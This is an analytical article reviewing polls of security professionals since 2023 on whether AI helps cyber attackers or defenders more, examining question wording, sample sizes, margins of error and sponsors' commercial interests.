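# Surveys of security professionals on AI attacks and AI defenses since 2023

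## What the surveys ask, who answers and who pays

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, security companies, consultancies and professional bodies have regularly polled network defenders about artificial intelligence (AI). Readers mostly turn to these polls to find out whether AI helps attackers more than it helps defenders. Two security companies run the best-known series. Darktrace has published an annual poll since 2024, and Deep Instinct has included questions about AI in its *Voice of SecOps* reports since 2023. (SecOps, or security operations, is the work of watching for attacks and responding to them.)

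Hardly anyone can directly measure how AI is affecting cyberattacks and defenses. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password or money, can look much the same whether a person or a language model wrote it, and companies seldom publish details of the attacks they suffer or stop. Darktrace's *State of AI Cyber Security 2024* (2024) acknowledges that defenders have almost no reliable way to tell whether attackers used AI. Organizations and journalists cite poll results instead, which are short enough for a headline. The World Economic Forum (2024), which hosts the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, described a debate there over whether attackers or defenders were winning and cited its own poll as evidence. During the next year's meeting, the news site Axios quoted a newer Forum poll of 321 participants in *AI seen as biggest cyber disruptor of 2025*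 (2025).

AI can serve either side in quite ordinary ways. An attacker can give a language model the public details of an accountant's job and colleagues and get back a fluent, personal email asking for an urgent payment, then repeat this for a thousand other accountants. On the defending side, CyberEdge Group's *2026 Cyberthreat Defense Report* (2026) describes AI agents that notice suspicious behavior and at once force a password reset or cut the affected computer off from the network. (They can also block a legitimate transaction by mistake, so CyberEdge advises starting with alerts and adding powers gradually.)

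The respondents fall into two main groups, chief information security officers (CISOs) and practitioners. A CISO is the executive responsible for an organization's security, who sets the budget, chooses the products and answers to the board. Practitioners do the hands-on work as analysts, incident responders, administrators or engineers. Many respondents are directors, managers and team leads, who rank between the two groups, and pollsters classify them differently. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2025* (2025) counts only chief information officers, CISOs and other security executives as executives, while Deep Instinct's 2023 poll also put directors and heads of department in the "C-suite". Darktrace's "executive" figures and Deep Instinct's "C-suite" figures therefore cover different groups of people.

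### Exposure, readiness and balance

An exposure question is about whether AI-powered attacks are affecting the respondent's own organization. In its 2024 poll, Darktrace asked people how far they agreed that AI-powered cyber threats "are already having a significant impact on my organization". They could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, with no neutral option. The published percentage combines "strongly" and "somewhat", which makes the agreement look firmer than it is. In the following year's poll, 74% of respondents agreed, about 27% strongly and 47% somewhat.

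The wording also doesn't define "impact". A successful break-in would count, and a month of extra work or a new budget item might too. "AI-powered" is hardly more precise, since respondents have to decide for themselves which attacks qualify. Deep Instinct measured exposure differently. It reported how many respondents had seen attacks increase over the past 12 months, and how many attributed the increase to criminals using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Respondents therefore had to judge why attacks had increased as well as whether they had.

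Pollsters also ask whether organizations are ready to defend themselves. In 2024, Darktrace asked respondents to consider their current security capabilities and say whether they agreed that "my organization is not adequately prepared to defend against AI-powered threats and attacks". A year later, it replaced the statement with four descriptions ranging from not adequately prepared to definitely prepared, which makes the two years' results harder to compare. Some readiness questions instead concern attacks on AI systems, which need not involve any AI on the attacker's side. PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026) reports that organizations feel least prepared for these attacks.

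Only a balance question compares attackers with defenders. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024* (2024) asked about the next two years: "will generative AI provide overall cyber advantage to attackers or ..." Respondents could choose attackers, defenders or a continued balance. This is much closer to what readers want to know, but it asks people who mostly see one organization to make a forecast about the whole world. It also covers only generative AI, leaving out the older kinds of machine learning that security products have used for years.

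Asking security professionals whether AI attacks affect them and whether they feel prepared does not establish whether attackers or defenders are gaining. For example, suppose a hospital's staff receive AI-written phishing emails every week. Its CISO can strongly agree that AI-powered threats have a significant impact, because the security team loses hours to them, and also call the hospital well prepared, because its filters and training catch nearly everything. The same CISO might still think that attackers are gaining on hospitals in general. Darktrace's *New Report Finds that 78% of Chief Information Security Officers Globally* (2025) reported that more CISOs felt an impact and that more felt prepared, but these results do not show which side had gained.

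### How a poll is made

Typically, a sponsor that wants something to publish hires a research firm, and the two agree on a questionnaire. Deep Instinct used Sapio Research in 2023, and Darktrace used AimPoint Group for *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Darktrace named no outside firm in the method notes of its two earlier reports. CyberEdge, whose poll has many sponsors, wrote its 27 questions "in partnership with our research sponsors".

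Research firms usually find respondents through an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, generally for a reward. Sapio invited its 652 respondents by email to fill in an online form, though Deep Instinct's release does not give the source of the addresses. CyberEdge gives more detail about its methods. Its software rejects anyone who doesn't have a security job or whose employer has fewer than 500 people, and stops them from trying again from the same internet address to collect the reward. CyberEdge then removes "speeders", who finish in a fraction of the normal time, and "cheaters", who answer in a pattern such as A, B, C, D, A, B, C, D. These checks are sensible, and the need for them suggests that rewards attract some unqualified or careless respondents.

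The World Economic Forum received 873 responses for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* and kept 804 after checking qualifications. It credits outside bodies such as the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, with contributing to the survey. The Forum also runs interviews, workshops and quick votes at its own events, and its reports can present figures from those votes alongside the survey results. In the 2024 edition, the finding that 90% of executives wanted urgent action on "cyber inequity" came from 120 people at a Forum meeting, while the result on the balance between attackers and defenders came from the main survey of 199.

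Finally, the sponsor picks a number for the press release. In March 2025 Darktrace led with the 78% of CISOs who reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats, up from the year before. Among all respondents the figure was 74%, unchanged from the year before. A day later *78 Percent of CISOs Seeing Significant Impact from AI-Powered Cyber Threats* (2025), in the trade magazine Security Today, repeated the story in nearly the same words. Such material can circulate for a long time. In September 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance republished a Darktrace post about a poll conducted in October and November 2025.

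### The main polls

The table lists the polls in order of fieldwork (the period when people answered). A dash means the sponsor's method note gives no figure.

| Poll | Sponsor | Fieldwork | People | Countries | Executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice of SecOps, 4th edition | Deep Instinct | June 2023 | 652 | 1 (US) | – |
| Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2024 | World Economic Forum, with Accenture | June–Oct 2023 | 199 | 49 (before screening) | – |
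| State of AI Cyber Security 2024 | Darktrace | Jan 2024 | nearly 1,800 | 14 | 28% |
| State of AI Cybersecurity 2025 | Darktrace | Sept 2024 | over 1,500 | 14 | about 30% |
| Global Digital Trust Insights 2026 | PwC | May–July 2025 | 3,887 | 72 | all, from business and technology |
| Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026 | World Economic Forum | Aug–Oct 2025 | 804 | 92 | 68% (CISOs alone: 39%) |
| State of AI Cybersecurity 2026 | Darktrace | Oct–Nov 2025 | 1,540 | 14 | 29% |
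| Cyberthreat Defense Report 2026 | CyberEdge and 12 sponsors | Nov–Dec 2025 | 1,200 | 17 | 40% |
| Global Digital Trust Insights 2027 | PwC | published Oct 2026 | 3,934 | 71 | "business and tech leaders" |

Darktrace's published breakdown of its 2026 poll respondents by job adds up to 112%, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The 29% for executives is probably right, since it matches the previous year. The error is more likely in the 20% for architects and engineers, because 8% would bring the total to exactly 100%.

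The share of executives in a survey can shift its results by a few points, but not by enough to make a worried profession look confident. In Darktrace's 2025 poll, 62% of executives called their organizations prepared, compared with 55% of all respondents, which implies about 52% of non-executives. If executives had made up 40% of that poll, as they did in CyberEdge's, the overall figure would have been about 56%. With the Forum's 68%, it would have been about 59%.

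Small organizations hardly appear in the vendors' polls. Darktrace and CyberEdge surveyed only organizations with at least 500 employees, and Deep Instinct only those with at least 1,000. The Forum includes smaller employers, and in its 2024 edition the organizations with the lowest revenue were more than twice as likely as the largest to say they lacked the resilience they needed. By contrast, a third of the executives PwC surveyed in 2025 came from companies with at least $5 billion in revenue, and many of its respondents run businesses and do not work in security.

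### What the sponsors sell

Security vendors sell the defenses their polls cover. Deep Instinct's software uses deep learning, a form of AI built on large neural networks, to block malicious files before they run. Darktrace's products learn what normal activity looks like inside a customer's network and flag or stop anything that departs from it. Darktrace's 2024 report closes with a description of the company's platform, and Deep Instinct's 2023 release quotes its chief executive, Lane Bess, saying that advanced AI is the only way to fight the new threats.

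CyberEdge sells research and marketing to such vendors. Its 2026 sponsors included Google Cloud Security, SentinelOne and XBOW, a company whose AI agents break into clients' applications to find flaws. CyberEdge says the report is for both security teams, who can compare themselves with their peers, and vendors, who can learn what potential customers worry about and gain "better market traction".

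The consultancies sell advice. PwC advises on cybersecurity among many other subjects, and Accenture, the Forum's partner on the 2024 report, has a security business whose global head co-signed the foreword. A consultancy gains less than a vendor does from alarm about one type of attack, but more from a finding that companies lack plans. PwC's 2027 summary includes such a finding, that only 39% have fully formalized plans for keeping operations going through cyber threats.

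Professional associations earn money from members, training and certificates. The largest, ISC2, has more than 265,000 certified members and associates and awards the CISSP, a widely held security qualification. In 2026 it was a top-tier sponsor of CyberEdge's survey, which included a question on the benefits of professional certification.

The World Economic Forum sells no security product, but companies pay to belong to it. It describes itself as an organization for public-private cooperation, and its 2024 report concludes that the world needs more such cooperation. It therefore has a message to promote, but that message depends little on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. This is a modest reason to give its results on that question more weight than a vendor's figures, though its sample of 199 people is small.

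### The margin of error

Sample size matters because of chance. If a pollster drew a second random sample from the same profession, the result would come out slightly different. The margin of error puts a size on that difference:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

Here p is the share of people who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. The factor 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level, which means that in about 95 of 100 random samples, the result would fall within the margin of error of the true figure.

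The readiness result in Darktrace's 2024 poll was roughly 60% of 1,800 people. The margin of error for that result would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,800) = 0.023, or about 2.3 percentage points either way, so the true figure would probably lie between 57.7% and 62.3%.

Smaller groups have wider margins of error. For a result near 50%, the margin is about ±7 points for the Forum's 199 respondents and about ±4.4 points for the roughly 500 executives in Darktrace's 2024 sample. A comparison between two years is subject to sampling error in both polls. With 1,800 people in one and 1,500 in the other, a change of less than about 3.4 points in a result near 60% could be due to chance.

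The margin of error formula assumes random sampling, in which every member of the profession has the same chance of selection. Darktrace, Deep Instinct, the Forum and CyberEdge do not describe sampling this way. CyberEdge still publishes a margin of 3% for its 1,200 respondents, which is what the formula gives after rounding up, but it sensibly tells readers to treat its results for single countries and industries as anecdotal. Surveying 18,000 people instead of 1,800 would shrink the calculated margin from 2.3 points to 0.7, but it would still miss the analysts who never sign up for survey panels.

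## The first polls after ChatGPT, 2023 to mid-2024

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, Deep Instinct polled 652 senior security staff at large US companies. In August it reported that 75% had seen attacks increase over the previous 12 months, with 85% attributing the rise to criminals using generative AI.

### Blaming AI for the attacks

Deep Instinct's release does not specify which respondents the 85% refers to. It could be all 652, but then at least 10% of them would have explained a rise they had not seen. More likely, it is only the 75% who had seen one. In that case, about 64% of all respondents (0.75 × 0.85) blamed generative AI, which is still a clear majority but 21 points below the figure in the release.

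Another problem is that the question covered 12 months beginning around June 2022, and ChatGPT did not exist for nearly half of that time. Other text generators existed, but few people used them.

ISC2, the professional association, asked its members something similar that winter, and far fewer blamed AI. In *The Real World Impact of AI on Cybersecurity Professionals* (2024), 54% of 1,123 members reported a substantial increase in threats over the previous six months. Of all respondents, 13% were confident they could link the increase to AI, while 41% could not make a definite connection. Among those who had seen an increase, about 24% blamed AI in ISC2's poll, compared with probably 85% in Deep Instinct's.

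Attacks did not change enough in half a year to explain a gap that size. ISC2 counted the people who could not tell whether attackers had used AI, while Deep Instinct mentioned no such group in its release. ISC2's result is more believable because defenders can seldom tell.

Splunk, which sells software for monitoring networks and investigating attacks, also had doubts in 2023. It polled 350 CISOs and executives of similar rank in May and June, according to Frontier Enterprise's *CISOs are now C-suite in nearly half of polled firms*. Most were worried about generative AI, but Splunk's *The CISO Report* describes many of their concerns as "still theoretical" and driven by media reports or researchers' demonstrations. Splunk had not seen attackers use generative AI extensively, or get better results with it than with phishing messages written by people. A security vendor gains nothing by playing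 down a threat, so this remark deserves some weight.

Darktrace's first poll followed in January 2024, with nearly 1,800 respondents in 14 countries. *State of AI Cyber Security 2024* reports that 74% agreed AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organization, and 89% expected such an impact "well into the future". The answers barely varied with job or company size, but ranged by region from 71% in Latin America to 84% in Asia-Pacific.

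The 74% is harder to interpret because only 56% of respondents in the same Darktrace poll said their organizations treated AI-powered threats as a separate issue from other threats. Since the 74% and the remaining 44% add up to 118%, at least 18% of respondents reported a significant impact from AI-powered threats at an organization that did not treat them as a separate issue. Some of these respondents may have been describing a general sense that attacks were getting faster and more convincing.

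### Feeling unprepared

Darktrace also found that 60% of respondents agreed their organization was "not adequately prepared" for AI-powered attacks. (The report's summary incorrectly gives this as "two in every three".) Nearly four in five chose "somewhat agree" or "somewhat disagree", and only 5% strongly disagreed that their organization was unprepared. By job title, security administrators were the most likely to agree, at 72%. Respondents at companies with more than 25,000 employees felt best prepared, and those at companies with 5,000 to 10,000 felt least prepared.

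Regional differences were much larger on preparedness than on exposure. In Asia-Pacific 80% called their organizations unprepared, compared with 46% in Latin America. Darktrace suggests that this reflects how often each region is attacked, and cites incident counts from IBM. Latin America's low share, 12% of the incidents IBM observed in 2023, fits that explanation, but Asia-Pacific's 23% does not, because it was lower than Europe's 32% and North America's 26%.

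Some of the gap may come from how people answer surveys. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and Darktrace's readiness statement was worded negatively, so this habit would have made them look less prepared. Respondents in Asia-Pacific also agreed more than others with several of Darktrace's statements about security products. They were the most likely to say that their organizations had taken steps to reduce the risks of using AI (83%, against 71% overall), which seems at odds with being unprepared.

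In ISC2's poll, only 26% said they were not prepared to deal with AI-driven security issues. ISC2's summary does not include the other 74%'s answers, so they may not all have felt ready. "AI-driven security issues" is also broader than Darktrace's "AI-powered threats and attacks", and could include problems with an employer's own AI tools. Still, the gap between 26% and 60% is wide for two polls taken within about two months of each other.

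Many of Darktrace's respondents felt unprepared but trusted AI products. In the survey, 71% were confident that AI-powered security tools could detect and block AI-powered attacks, and 66% that such tools could stop threats automatically. (Darktrace's contrasting headline figure of 15% for traditional tools includes only people who were "extremely confident" in them.) These views are compatible if respondents thought good tools existed but their own organizations lacked them or the people to run them. Respondents did rank shortages of knowledge and staff among the biggest obstacles, above budget. But when Darktrace asked about priorities, 59% chose adding AI-powered tools and only 11% chose hiring more security staff.

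Deep Instinct's respondents were similarly divided in 2023, when 46% believed generative AI would make their organization more vulnerable to attack and 70% said it was helping employees' productivity and collaboration. By then, 69% worked at organizations that had adopted generative AI tools. Privacy was their top worry (39%), followed by undetectable phishing (37%) and a greater volume and speed of attacks (33%), so some of the 46% may have feared leaking data into chatbots rather than attackers.

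In April 2024 Deep Instinct polled another 500 security professionals, but it led with different questions. In its announcement, carried by the trade site SecurityInfoWatch as *Deep Instinct* (2024), the company reported that 75% had changed their security strategy in the past year because of AI-powered threats and 73% were focusing more on prevention, which Deep Instinct sells. The 75% matches the 2023 figure for people who had seen more attacks, but the two measure different things and can't be used to show a trend.

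BetaNews' *97 percent of organizations worried about AI security threats* reports from the same poll that 53% felt pressure from their board to adopt tools that would prevent the next attack. A CISO may well change strategy because directors have read about AI-written malware, even if the organization has never encountered any. The poll also found that 42% used preventive products against attackers' AI and 41% relied on endpoint detection and response, software that watches laptops and servers for signs of a break-in. Only 31% planned to spend more on endpoint detection and response to prepare for unknown attacks.

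### Who gains more from AI

Answers differed more on whether AI would favor attackers or defenders than on exposure or readiness. Splunk's CISOs were the most pessimistic. In mid-2023, 70% of them said generative AI would give attackers a slight or significant advantage, and 17% said the same of defenders. Among healthcare CISOs, 88% expected attackers to have the advantage. Confidence in defenders was highest in Asia-Pacific, at 24%, against 17% in Western Europe and 12% in North America. In Darktrace's poll, Asia-Pacific was the least prepared region.

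Between June and October 2023, the World Economic Forum asked whether generative AI would favor attackers or defenders over the next two years. Of the respondents, 55.9% said attackers, 35.1% expected a continued balance and 8.9% said defenders. With only 199 qualified respondents, each figure is rough, but the lead for attackers over defenders is far too large to be due to chance.

Many of the 199 were not security professionals. The Forum sorts respondents into "cyber leaders", such as CISOs, and "business leaders", such as chief executives and board members. It does not give the size of each group, but the percentages it published for each group on another question, to two decimal places, fit 105 cyber leaders and 86 business leaders. The Forum's often-quoted 56% is thus partly the opinion of business leaders. It did not publish the balance answers by group.

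Asked for their main concern about generative AI's effect on security, 46% of the same respondents chose better phishing, malware and deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video), while 20% chose data leaks. The Forum describes one such attack, on a software company in August 2023. The attacker texted employees about health insurance enrollment, and one of them entered a password on a fake website. The attacker then phoned that employee, using AI for the only time in the attack to imitate a colleague's voice, and asked for the one-time code that protected the account. The employee was suspicious but gave the code, and the attacker used it to add a device to the account.

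Polls from the following winter were less gloomy. In November 2023 the Cloud Security Alliance collected 2,486 responses from IT and security professionals for the *State of AI and Security Survey Report* (Baron, 2024). Asked whether AI would be more beneficial to security teams or to "malicious 3rd parties", 34% chose security teams, 31% said both equally and 25% chose the malicious parties. Another 9% said neither or thought it was too early to tell. Google Cloud paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. It sells AI tools to security teams, so unlike most sponsors it had something to gain from optimistic results.

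ISC2's members fell somewhere in between. According to TechRepublic's *ISC2 Research*, ISC2 showed them the statement "AI and ML benefit cybersecurity professionals more than they do criminals" (ML is machine learning). Only 28% agreed, while 37% disagreed and 32% were unsure. ISC2 described this as a slim margin in favor of the professionals, although more members disagreed than agreed. The share who thought criminals benefit more is at most 37% and probably lower, since anyone who expected both sides to benefit equally should also have disagreed.

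Splunk asked about this again in December 2023 and January 2024, surveying 1,650 security executives in nine countries. In Splunk's *State of Security 2024* (2024), 45% expected adversaries to benefit most from generative AI and 43% expected defenders to. The rest thought the effects would cancel out. A two-point gap would be too small to distinguish from a tie even in a random sample of this size. Healthcare was again the most pessimistic industry, with 52% expecting adversaries to benefit most, and India was the most optimistic country, with 51% choosing defenders.

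| Poll | Fieldwork | People | Attackers gain more | Even, neither or unsure | Defenders gain more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splunk, CISOs | May–June 2023 | 350 | 70% | about 13% | 17% |
| World Economic Forum | June–Oct 2023 | 199 | 56% | 35% | 9% |
| Cloud Security Alliance (Baron) | Nov 2023 | 2,486 | 25% | 40% | 34% |
| ISC2 | Nov–Dec 2023 | 1,123 | at most 37% | at least 32% | 28% |
| Splunk, security executives | Dec 2023–Jan 2024 | 1,650 | 45% | about 12% | 43% |

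Cybersecurity Dive's article on Splunk's near-tie also cited a less hopeful view from Moody's, the credit-rating agency, that generative AI would probably favor attackers in the short to medium term. It quoted the Splunk strategist Audra Streetman, who said that which side had the advantage depended largely on an organization's own security strategy. If Streetman is right, respondents answering about "attackers" and "defenders" in general may have been thinking of quite different organizations.

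### What the polls agreed on, and why they differed

Large majorities in all these polls thought AI was useful for defense. In ISC2's poll, 82% said it would make them more efficient at work. In the Cloud Security Alliance's, 63% thought it would improve their organization's security, and more than 95% of Darktrace's respondents said AI products improved the speed and efficiency of their defenses. Among Splunk's CISOs, 70% thought AI favored attackers and 86% expected generative AI to ease staff and skills shortages on their teams, so at least 56% held both views.

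The disagreement over which side gains more is harder to explain. Differences in the technology named in the question cannot be the main reason. The Forum and Splunk asked about generative AI, which in 2023 people associated with chatbots and fake voices. ISC2 and the Cloud Security Alliance asked about AI in general, including older detection software, which should make defenders look better. But ISC2's members were hardly optimistic, and Splunk's second group gave defenders their highest score in the table when asked about generative AI.

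The Forum's poll let respondents predict a continued balance, and about a third did. Splunk's second poll also had a neutral answer, that the two sides would "cancel each other out", but only about 12% chose it. Perhaps "remain balanced" sounds like a safe forecast to someone without a firm view, whereas "cancel each other out" is a definite claim about what AI will do. The two polls differ more on defenders, who got 9% in the Forum's and 43% in Splunk's, than on attackers, who got 56% and 45%. The neutral options cannot account for all of the difference in the defenders' shares.

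The results line up best with when the polls were taken. A majority expected attackers to gain more in both polls that began in mid-2023, but in none of the three winter polls. Splunk points out that the share favoring defenders rose from 17% to 43% in eight months, and suggests that security teams had begun to see what generative AI could do as vendors built it into their products. That is plausible, and a 26-point rise is far too large to be due to chance in samples of 350 and 1,650. But Splunk had also changed the question, from which side would have an advantage to which would "benefit most", and had surveyed a broader group of security executives rather than just CISOs and their equivalents. Respondents probably did become less pessimistic over those months, but it is impossible to tell by how much, because no sponsor had yet repeated the same question about attackers and defenders with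 the same kind of people.

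## Whether confidence rose, late 2024 to late 2026

Darktrace's polls are the best evidence on whether confidence changed, because the company has asked about readiness three times. The share of respondents who felt unprepared for AI-powered attacks was 60% in January 2024, 45% in September 2024 and 46% in October and November 2025. In April 2026 Darktrace called the decline a possible sign that security programs were improving, and said that progress had since "apparently stalled". The entire decline came between the first two polls, when Darktrace also changed how it presented the question.

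### Darktrace's changing question

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity* (2025) replaced the first poll's statement with four grades of readiness. Of the respondents, 7.6% were "not adequately prepared", 37.2% "somewhat prepared", 37.9% "prepared" and 17.3% "definitely prepared". The 45% combines the two lowest grades, and about five in six of that group were "somewhat prepared". The report's web page omits this breakdown and describes all 45% as not feeling prepared.

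A year later, Darktrace's *The Threat Landscape* (2026), a chapter of the third report, changed the labels back, showing all three polls as agreement or disagreement with the original statement. The 37% listed as "somewhat prepared" in the 2025 report are now listed as those who "somewhat agree" that they are not adequately prepared. Respondents can't have seen both versions, and Darktrace does not explain the difference. The table uses the 2026 labels.

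| "We are NOT adequately prepared for AI-powered threats" | Jan 2024 | Sept 2024 | Oct–Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Somewhat agree | 43% | 37% | 37% |
| Somewhat disagree | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Strongly disagree | 5% | 17% | 16% |

If respondents saw the original statement in September 2024, the 60% and the later 45% can be fairly compared. If they saw the four grades, much of the fall could come from the new wording, because it is easier to call an organization "definitely prepared" than to strongly disagree that it is unprepared.

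Answers to other questions in the same two polls changed much less. The share confident that AI-powered tools could detect and block AI-powered attacks rose from 71% to 75%, slightly more than chance would explain. Confidence that such tools could stop threats automatically stayed at about 66%, and the share "extremely confident" in traditional tools went from 15% to 14%. Darktrace does report that confidence in security teams' ability to use AI products grew to 73%, but doesn't say by how much. If organizations had become much better prepared in eight months, confidence in the tools would probably have risen more.

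The regional results also hint at a wording effect. If respondents in Asia-Pacific tend to agree with statements, replacing the statement with grades would have removed the effect of that tendency, and the region's unprepared share did fall by more than the average, from 80% to 58%. The technology news site DIGIT published some of the 2024 results by country. Compared with those results, the share fell by similar amounts in Japan (from 90% to 66%), Australia (78% to 54%) and Singapore (72% to 53%). But these countries also started high, so they had more room to improve.

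Japan was back up to 77% in the third poll, while only 21% of Brazilians felt unprepared. With 14 countries in the poll, the average country had about 110 respondents. For samples of that size, Japan's 11-point rise is within the range of chance, but its gap with Brazil is not. Language may contribute to differences like this, because a translated "somewhat" can be stronger or weaker than the English word. (For its own 2026 survey, the World Economic Forum used generative AI to translate the questions into five languages, and people revised the results.)

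Darktrace's 2025 report also contains two errors about the trend. It gives the earlier share of respondents who said they were unprepared as 72%, but that was the figure for security administrators alone in *State of AI Cyber Security 2024*, so the fall looks like 27 points instead of 15. It also puts the growth in strong confidence at "only 2%", although the share choosing the most confident answer had risen from 5% to 17%.

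Results differ by question even within one poll. In September 2024, 66% of respondents were significantly or extremely confident in their security team's ability to defend against AI-powered attacks, but only 55% counted as prepared. Confidence probably rose somewhat during 2024, but likely by less than 15 points.

There is no sign that confidence had risen further by late 2025. The change from 45% to 46% is well within the margin of error of about ±3.5 points, and all four answers were nearly the same as before. Respondents also rated obstacles to their defenses from 1 to 5, and all seven that Darktrace compares between the two years scored higher in 2025. Insufficient knowledge of AI rose from 3.06 to 3.26, and lack of management recognition from 2.61 to 2.95. Chance would rarely move an average by more than about 0.1 in samples this large, so confidence seems more likely to have fallen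 slightly than to have stayed the same.

In the poll behind Darktrace's April 2026 post, 54% of respondents disagreed that they were unprepared, so the post's headline, that "few feel ready to stop them", overstates how unprepared they felt.

### The CISO headline

The share of all respondents reporting a significant impact from AI-powered threats hardly changed, at 74%, 74% and 73%. Among CISOs, it rose from 73% to 78%, the figure in the headline of Darktrace's March 2025 release.

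That rise could be due to chance. Darktrace polled about 500 executives the first time and about 440 the second, so the margin of error on the change is about ±5.5 points. If the share of executives who felt affected rose by five points while the total stayed level, the share among other respondents must have fallen by about two. The polls support that fall as much as they support the rise.

The release also reported a much larger change in CISOs' confidence. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *CISOs report increase in AI-powered cyber threats impacting their organizations* (2025), more than 60% felt adequately prepared, up by nearly 15 points. That change is too large to be due to chance, but the wording might explain it. The increase among CISOs was also no larger than in the sample as a whole, where the share who felt prepared rose from 40% to 55%.

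The flat overall result is odd if the question measures actual attacks, since both attackers and defenders had far better AI tools in late 2025 than in early 2024. Many respondents may have been giving a general impression of the threat instead. In the third poll, 92% agreed that AI-powered threats were forcing them to "significantly upgrade" their defenses, so at least 19% agreed without reporting a significant impact. They may have been preparing for attacks they expected, or they may simply have agreed with a statement that sounded reasonable.

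Answers varied by industry. In September 2024, 80% of respondents in retail and 79% in technology reported a significant impact, compared with 54% in government. Darktrace found that government agencies were also behind in protecting their own use of AI, so some may have been paying less attention to the subject.

### Executives and practitioners

Executives reported both more impact from AI-powered threats and more confidence than practitioners did. In the September 2024 poll, 78% of CIOs and CISOs reported a significant impact, compared with 65% of SecOps practitioners. Among executives, 62% considered their organization prepared, compared with 49% of SecOps practitioners and 47% of security architects and engineers.

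Each group of hands-on practitioners in these comparisons made up only 6% to 8% of the sample, or roughly 95 to 120 people, so the margin of error on a comparison with executives is about 10 or 11 points. The two 13-point gaps only just exceed it.

Executives may have a better overview, which would explain why they see both more impact and more preparation. A CISO sees the whole budget, the recovery plans, the contracts with outside responders and a summary of every serious incident. An analyst who spends the day sorting alerts may not know about an agreement for extra help during an attack.

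Darktrace instead argues that practitioners can see where defenses fall short because they fight AI-powered attackers every day. But in its own survey, practitioners were less likely than executives to report a significant impact, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The report also calls practitioners "especially worried" about the long term, based on 90% against 88%, but the survey included too few practitioners for a two-point difference to mean anything.

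The answers about technology are better evidence of overconfidence. Among executives, 60% said they knew exactly which types of AI their security products used, compared with 42% of all respondents. Executives were also more likely to say they were familiar with generative adversarial networks, a fairly specialized technique in which two neural networks train against each other (74%, compared with 30% of SecOps practitioners). Darktrace suggests that leaders are expected to show confidence and may have a looser idea of what "familiar" means. If executives use "familiar" loosely, they may well use "prepared" loosely too.

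Practitioners were also much less confident in AI products. About 25% of all respondents lacked significant confidence that AI-powered tools could detect and block AI-powered attacks, compared with 45% of analysts and 55% of administrators. Darktrace describes these groups as "slightly less confident", which understates the difference. They are the most likely to see false alarms and missed attacks, so their doubts deserve attention despite the small samples.

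A similar gap had appeared in January 2024, when 79% of executives and 54% of hands-on staff said their organization had taken steps to reduce the risks of using AI. Because this is a question of fact, the answers should have roughly matched if both groups worked for similar organizations. Either executives were counting measures that hadn't reached the people doing the work, or practitioners hadn't heard about measures that existed. Polling one person per organization can't show which explanation is right. That would require asking a CISO and an analyst at the same company, then checking what the company had done.

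Executives, directors, managers and team leads made up about three quarters of Darktrace's respondents in both September 2024 and late 2025, so the overall readiness result mostly reflects management's opinion.

### The polls of 2026

Exposure looks lower when pollsters ask about actual damage. In March 2026 the consultancy BCG, working with GLG, a company that connects clients with experts, surveyed 302 CISOs and found that 35% had experienced AI-enabled attacks with a significant operational or financial impact. That is less than half of the 73% in Darktrace's latest poll, which did not define "impact". The two polls surveyed different people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since Darktrace's CISOs had tended to report more impact than their staff. BCG's figure has a weakness too, because some organizations could not identify what an AI-powered phishing attack would look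 like in their own systems.

PwC and Cisco both published large polls in autumn 2026, but their respondents answered before that season's rise in AI-assisted attacks had ended. PwC surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders between May and July. Cisco's respondents had all answered by September 29, when it published the results.

Muncaster (2026), in *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, reported that 52% of respondents to PwC's survey named adversarial AI attacks as the biggest gap in their preparedness. PwC describes this threat as "attacks targeting AI systems", such as an attempt to trick a company's chatbot into revealing customer data, so the figure does not measure concern about attackers who use AI. Markovic (2026), in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*, adds that about half of the security and technology executives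 put such attacks among their top five gaps. The 52% is therefore probably the share who included them in a list of five, and many of these people may have considered another threat more serious.

PwC also asked about "AI-enabled attacks", and more than half of respondents put three kinds in their top five: AI-directed botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning. Botnets are networks of hijacked computers. Adversarial attacks subtly alter an AI system's input so that it gives a wrong answer, and data poisoning adds misleading records to a model's training data. Only the botnets clearly involve an attacker using AI, so even this question provides little evidence about whether attackers are ahead.

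The results suggest that executives' worries have shifted. In PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, from a year earlier, organizations felt least prepared for attacks on cloud services (33%), attacks on connected products (28%), data breaches at suppliers (27%) and quantum computing (26%). Attacks on AI systems were not among these four. The jump from 33% to about half for the top threat is less informative, because PwC may have changed the list or the number of answers people could choose.

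PwC's findings on AI agents are more relevant to the contest between attackers and defenders. Fewer than a quarter of leaders would let agents contain and fix attacks without human approval, and most would limit them to low-risk actions or keep a person in charge. Muncaster reports that 55% saw the technology's reliability as a barrier to wider use, and 44% of CISOs named a shortage of skills in overseeing AI. This caution is reasonable, since an agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system can do as much harm as an intruder. But it slows defenders somewhat, while attackers can let agents run freely because they don't have to worry about breaking the victim's systems.

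Cisco, which sells networking and security products, asked 8,000 people what would have made the biggest difference in their last security incident. *Relentless Defense* (Cisco, 2026) reports that six in ten named something about their organization, such as disconnected teams, scattered data or a lack of skills. Cisco calls its respondents "practitioners", but those it quotes include a chief security officer and a head of security. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Organisational complexity hurts cyber security*, describes them as organizational leaders with security responsibilities, in 30 markets. The survey was double-blind, which in market research usually means that respondents and sponsor don't know each other's identity.

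The six-in-ten result concerns security incidents in general, so it doesn't show whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. It still helps explain why better tools may not make people feel safer. Only 14% of Cisco's respondents could update their security controls in real time, while 60% needed a day or longer. If several departments have to approve a change, detecting the attack faster saves little time.

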